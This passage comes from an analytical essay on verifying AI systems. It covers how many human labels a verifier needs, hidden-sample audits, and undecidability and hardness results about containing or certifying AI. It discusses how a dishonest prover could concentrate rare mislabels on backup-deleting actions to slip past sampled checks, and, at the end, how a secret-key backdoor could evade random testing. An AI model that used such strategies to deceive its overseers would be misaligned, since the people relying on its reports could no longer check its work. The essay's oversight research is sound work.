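For rules that forbid up to d intervals, this reduces the buyer's label count to √d/ε², which matches the lower bound. In the server example, the buyer needs about 3,200 labels instead of 10,000. For rules made up of k separate rectangles, where a case must fall within certain ranges on several features at once, the paper gives a protocol whose label count grows as k^(6/7). With a million rectangles, k^(6/7) is about 140,000, a sevenfold reduction, but this leaves out logarithmic factors and a large power of 1/ε that could easily cancel the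 saving. These counts exclude the honest seller's labels because he is assumed to know the source of cases exactly.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) studies a seller who publishes one certificate that any number of buyers can check later, each on her own data. Many training methods can be described as a series of statistical questions, such as what share of cases has a certain property, and each question may depend on earlier answers. The best known methods need about √k examples to answer k such questions, because a learner that keeps returning to the same data starts to fit its quirks. The certificate lists the answers, and a buyer can check them all at once with about log k examples because her data played no part in choosing the questions. For a million questions and an allowed error of 0.1 in each answer, she needs about 1,400 examples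 instead of 100,000, ignoring constants.

This exponential saving is consistent with the √d bound. Ngo and Kim use that bound to prove that a verifier who uses such questions to show that a rule is nearly the best in its class needs a number of questions exponential in √d. The logarithm of that number is again about √d.

### Is checking much easier than doing?

Testing a model that a seller offers can't show that it is nearly the best of its kind, because that claim also concerns all the models he didn't offer, and the tests reveal nothing about those. People who expect AI oversight to take little effort often rely on the idea that checking work is far easier than producing it. A solved sudoku supports this idea because, unlike the seller's model, the grid contains everything needed to check it.

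Checking still takes far fewer labels than learning when the overseer has an absolute standard. If she wants a filter that errs on at most 1% of cases, 300 random cases without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence. Learning such a filter could take on the order of d/ε labels, or 100 million for d = 1,000,000. The check requires only correct labels on random cases, so it works even if the seller is dishonest.

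When the buyer wants the best available filter and people disagree, the number of random labelled examples she needs can grow as slowly as the square root of d, but no slower, while the number needed for learning grows in proportion to d. For some classes, verification may take about as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one where it does if the accepted rule must belong to the class. But every label in their hard problem is "yes", and the buyer's difficulty is finding out which cases are common, which an overseer with plenty of unlabelled cases could do without asking anyone. Mutreja and Shafer think other classes are probably just as hard when the buyer may accept a rule from outside the class. Nobody has yet found a measure that determines how many examples verification needs for every class, as the VC dimension does for learning.

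### What carries over to human labels on AI behaviour

Hiding known cases among unknown ones is practical for oversight. An AI system that predicts human judgements could label a million logged actions of an agent, and people would have to judge only the hidden sample. Reviewers don't always agree, but a panel's majority vote can come close to a fixed label. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 11 is wrong about three times in 10,000. The probability that all 148 panels are right is then about 96%, and the panels give 1,628 answers in total. On cases where reviewers split almost evenly, even a large panel gives no stable label, and an honest system would fail the test.

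This check misses mistakes that all reviewers share. A dishonest prover can also choose where to be wrong, because the guarantee limits only how often the model errs on average. With 148 hidden cases, a prover who mislabels one action in 1,000 escapes detection 86% of the time, and those actions could all be of one kind, such as commands that delete backups. To catch lies that rare with the same confidence, the overseer needs about 3,700 hidden labels, and she needs twice as many for lies half as common.

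The assumption least likely to hold in practice is that the cases the overseer checks come from the same source as the cases in deployment. Suppose a filter errs on 1% of the checked cases, and 5% of the cases in deployment are of a kind absent from the checked ones. Its error in deployment could be almost 6%, and the overseer could not detect this by labeling more cases from the old source. Ngo and Kim's protocol deals with part of the problem, since each buyer tests the certificate on her own data and the guarantee holds for that data even if the seller used a different source. But the protocol is sure to accept an honest certificate only if the two sources match, so a buyer with unusual data may have to reject it and learn nothing more.

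The overseer's own data can also become outdated, because an AI agent affects which situations arise next, users find new tasks for it, and attackers look for inputs that the filter handles badly. She can draw fresh cases from deployment and repeat the check, but this makes verification recurring work. Even then, each check covers only the period from which she drew the cases.

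## Proofs that no test can certify every AI system

Random checks show how often a model errs on cases like the ones in the sample. An overseer might also want a guarantee that an AI system will never delete her company's backups, whatever inputs it receives. No finite sample can give her that guarantee, but she could also analyse the system's program. However, mathematicians proved long ago that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it can ever do a given kind of harm. Several recent papers conclude from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

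### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Given a tool meant to do this, a programmer can write a program that runs the tool on the program's own code, then loops forever if the tool predicts it will stop and stops if the tool predicts it will run forever. The tool is wrong about this program, and the same trick works against every other tool.

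The result carries over to harm. Take any program P that can't touch the backups, and write a new program with two lines:

1. Run P.
2. Delete the backups.

The new program deletes the backups if and only if P stops. A tool that could always tell whether a program deletes backups would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction*.

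In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every *non-trivial* property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. The proof is again a reduction, showing that a test for such a property could also decide whether any program P stops. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, and some program Q has it. Then the program "run P, discard its output, then do what Q does" has the property exactly when P stops. If the do-nothing program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it. Rice's theorem covers only what programs do, so a tool can still check whether a program's text is shorter than 100 lines.

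Sometimes no one can tell whether even a very short program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been neither proved nor disproved, states that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and running it for a million steps reveals nothing wrong but doesn't settle the question.

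### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the reduction to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They call it containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to decide whether a given program will do harm on a given input. Their proof uses the two-line program above, with "harm humans" as the second line. To extend the result from arbitrary programs to an AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, as a person with pencil and paper could in principle. They conclude that total containment is impossible.

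The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim than the one in its text, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. The theorem proves that every checker fails on some program, but it doesn't prove that any one AI defeats every checker. It also depends on the second half of the definition, which requires the strategy to let the machine act whenever this is harmless. An operator can prevent all harm from the machine by leaving it switched off, but she also gives up its benefits.

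Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the practical difficulty with the much simpler question of which very small programs stop. They noted that about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They listed 181,385,789 five-state machines, decided whether each one stops, and found that the longest run before stopping takes 47,176,870 steps. A computer checked the whole proof. This finite class therefore has a complete answer to a question that no procedure can answer for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had pointed out that undecidability permits this, though the difficulty must grow without limit as the machines get larger.

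### An argument that proves too much

Rice's theorem doesn't show that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system, because the same reasoning would show that nobody can guarantee the correctness of a calculator. By the theorem, no procedure can pick out exactly those programs that add two whole numbers correctly. Some programs are hard to check even individually. Suppose a program for adding a and b first searches the even numbers from 4 up to a for one that isn't the sum of two primes. It returns a + b + 1 if it finds one, and a + b otherwise. This program adds correctly for all inputs only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, is true.

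Engineers can prove that a calculator adds correctly because they choose a design they understand and prove things about that design. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Programmers have even verified an operating system.

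Rice's theorem implies that no test can decide, for every program, whether it adds correctly, just as no test can decide, for every program, whether it causes harm. Particular programs can still be proved to add correctly, so the lack of a test that works for every program does not mean that no program can pass a reliable test.

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that developers could build one that can't, and that a machine able to run any program would still choose programs that help it with its task. The first reply is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run code. But a checker can examine the particular program an agent writes before it runs.

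### A test that may decline

Pérez-Acle studies such a checker. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper may approve one only on finite evidence that a machine can verify. If a program opens the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running a copy until it does. But no method can confirm, for every program that never opens the safe, that it never will. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every customer, the gatekeeper can't reliably confirm violations either, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

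A gatekeeper that approves only programs with a safety proof never approves an unsafe program, but it will reject some safe ones. Suppose a program counts as unsafe if it opens the safe, and one program searches for a proof that would get it approved and opens the safe if it finds one. Approving this program would mean such a proof exists, and the program would find it and open the safe, so a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must reject it. The search therefore fails and the safe stays shut, which makes the rejected program safe. The program has to contain the gatekeeper's rules, but it is only slightly longer than they are. Adding a rule that approves it creates a new gatekeeper, which must reject a new program built the same way.

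Anyone who trusts the gatekeeper can see that the refused program is safe. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related limit. Under its definitions, an AI system that is accurate and trusted at checking programs for harmful behaviour can't also be a human-level reasoner at that task.

An overseer loses very little by refusing a program designed to outwit the checker. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Neither the simulations nor the theorem shows how much useful software a cautious gatekeeper would refuse, because random programs differ from useful ones and the theorem guarantees only that the list of approved programs omits some safe program. In practice, a gatekeeper needs a list that includes every program it has to admit and none that it has to refuse,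 and it can admit or refuse the rest.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a power of the system's size. Exhaustive solvers for small networks are sound and complete but can take exponentially long. Some faster tools certify a network's behaviour over a limited range of inputs and decline to certify the rest. A verifier that approves every system is complete and tractable, but it is useless because it also certifies the misaligned ones.

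The first of the argument's two parts is computational. Rice's theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation, but Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models can't, because their context and precision are limited. The relevant result for these models is that checking properties of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

Agarwal illustrates the second part, on tests, with systems that receive a number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. The example's standard counts a system as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only in their answers to numbers between those two, so tests that use other numbers can't distinguish them. Agarwal proves that for any nine tests, there is some standard for which a sound verifier must reject aligned systems over a range of thresholds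 at least 0.05 wide.

But this proof fixes the standard after the verifier has chosen its tests. A verifier that knows the standard can tell the two thresholds apart with a single test at 0.05. If it can read the program, it can look up the threshold without any tests. The second part therefore limits only verifiers that see nothing but a system's answers, and even they need many tests only for some classes of systems, such as the forbidden-action example, and few for thresholds.

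A test that is sound and fast is often enough for safety. An overseer who gives up completeness will fail to certify some good systems, and the trilemma doesn't determine how many of those she would have wanted to use.

### Systems that always stop

Developers can also build systems that are easier to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, each with a proof of safety.

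They also recommend that every system be certain to stop. A standard neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each output. If its input has L bits and a program can judge its outputs, then whether all its outputs are acceptable is decidable, because a computer can in principle test all 2^L inputs. This is often impractical. Testing every 64-bit input would take 585 years at a billion tests per second, and even a short sentence usually takes up more than 64 bits.

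A less demanding option is a filter, in which a judge examines each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every released output then has the judge's approval, regardless of how the network works internally. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. If the judge is a person, every output requires a query to a human. If it is a model trained to imitate people, it may miss the same errors they do, like the predictor in a debate.

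The halting problem arises again with agents because they call a model repeatedly until it reports that the task is finished, which may never happen. If an agent is limited to T steps, every such question has a computable answer. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs, about as long as running them.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no test can certify every AI system even if all the systems are finite. The argument rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide whether a property holds across all possible finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can, in principle, certify any fixed finite system. An overseer usually has only one system to certify, so this concession makes the argument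 much weaker.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system that rewrites itself, whether the next modification will keep it safe, and infers that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting safety certificates. The proof applies Rice's theorem to modifications, so the reply about calculators works here too. Developers can refuse any new version that comes without its own safety proof, though the system must then wait for each proof to be checked.

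Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. A proof checker can end this chain because it is a short program that never changes. Gumbau Mezquita objects that weak supervisors see only a finite part of a system's behaviour. That is true of supervisors who only run tests, but a proof about a program's code can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whatever its input, can be verified from its code without any tests.

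### Networks that training finds

The replies above work best for software that people design, and nobody designs the behaviour of a large neural network. Training searches through the possible settings of billions of numbers for one that scores well, so developers get a working system without an explanation of why it works. Building a proof from the network's parts doesn't help much either. A network stops because each of its layers stops, but harmlessness can't be proved layer by layer because no layer is harmless or harmful by itself. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds that even aligned systems can do harm together.

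This is the best answer to the claim that engineers choose what to build, and it explains why a safety proof is so much harder to find for a language model than for a calculator. It doesn't rule out such a proof, because a trained network is one particular finite program, and Rice's theorem doesn't limit what people can prove about it.

To prove that the difficulty is an impossibility, someone would first have to define harm precisely. They would then have to show that the networks that training actually produces, not only specially constructed ones, have no safety proof that anyone could find with realistic resources. This would have to hold for every way of obtaining an equally capable system, including searching for a network and its proof at the same time, and training a network freely and then confining it with a filter simple enough to verify. None of these papers proves this. Großmann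 cites Alfonseca and colleagues and Agarwal in arguing that alignment isn't solvable, but grants that their results concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

None of these replies includes a safety proof for a large language model. It is still unknown whether training can produce capable networks with such proofs.

### How many human answers?

These theorems set no minimum number of human queries for any particular system. They assume an exact definition of harm, so nobody needs to ask a person what counts as harmful. They limit what a computer can work out from that definition.

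A few correct answers can settle many undecidable questions. Suppose an overseer wants to know which of 1,000 programs will ever try to delete the backups. No general procedure can tell her. But if someone told her how many will, she could run all 1,000 side by side in a sealed simulation until that many had tried, and she would then know that the others never will. A number from 0 to 1,000 takes ten bits, so ten yes/no answers would settle all 1,000 questions. However, nobody may be able to supply those answers, and the simulation may have to run for an extremely long time.

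Where proofs are available, they can greatly reduce human work. To accept the result about five-state machines, a person has to understand the statement and trust the proof checker, but doesn't have to review 181 million verdicts. For an AI system, the statement to be proved would have to define harm, and people would have to supply that definition. How much work this takes depends on how complex their standards are and which questions they can answer.

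### "The Alignment Trap"

Exponential bounds seem more relevant to practice than undecidability because they apply to finite systems. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that more capable AI needs a lower error rate, while the computation needed to verify it grows exponentially. According to the paper's central theorem, checking a system's safety is coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances", so no known method is fast in every case.

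The proof starts from a logical formula with m yes/no variables. Yao constructs a system that reads m bits, substitutes them into the formula, and acts safely only if the formula is true. The system is perfectly safe if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations, and checking whether it is true for all of them is a classic hard problem. If the formula fails for a single combination, the system errs on one input in 2^m. The proof therefore covers only error tolerances below 2^(−m).

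Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful systems. The theorem applies only to tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits, so it covers that rate only if m is 29 or less. A computer can test all of the roughly 537 million possible 29-bit inputs. With 100 bits, the theorem applies only to tolerances below about 10^(−30). Yao calls a system more capable if it has a larger m, so more capable systems fall further outside the theorem's range, although Yao claims the opposite.

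Random testing can distinguish a perfectly safe system from one that errs more than once in a billion cases, whatever m is. Three billion random inputs without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that. This is a modest job for a computer if a program can recognise failures, but a person judging each case at the pace of the human in Pong would need 76 years without a break. So much human labour is needed because the tolerance is tiny and no program recognises harm, not because of the coNP theorem.

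Yao also argues that safe systems are vanishingly rare, on the assumption that only one of the 2^(2^m) possible yes/no functions of m input bits is safe. This argument proves too much, because by the same count the correct rule for one binary digit of the sum of two four-bit numbers is one function out of about 10^77. Engineers can still build adders because they don't pick functions at random, and training doesn't either.

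Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI will search for situations where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs, which random testing doesn't target. But the hardness proof also requires a worst-case system, one with a hard formula built into it, and searching for bad inputs doesn't build such a formula into the system.

A person or an AI that wanted to hide something might build a system that tests cannot certify. Yao describes one that becomes dangerous only when an input matches a secret key, so finding the danger is as hard as breaking the encryption. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but anyone with the key could trigger it at will. An overseer can protect herself by refusing every network without a safety proof, but for now that would rule out nearly all the useful ones.
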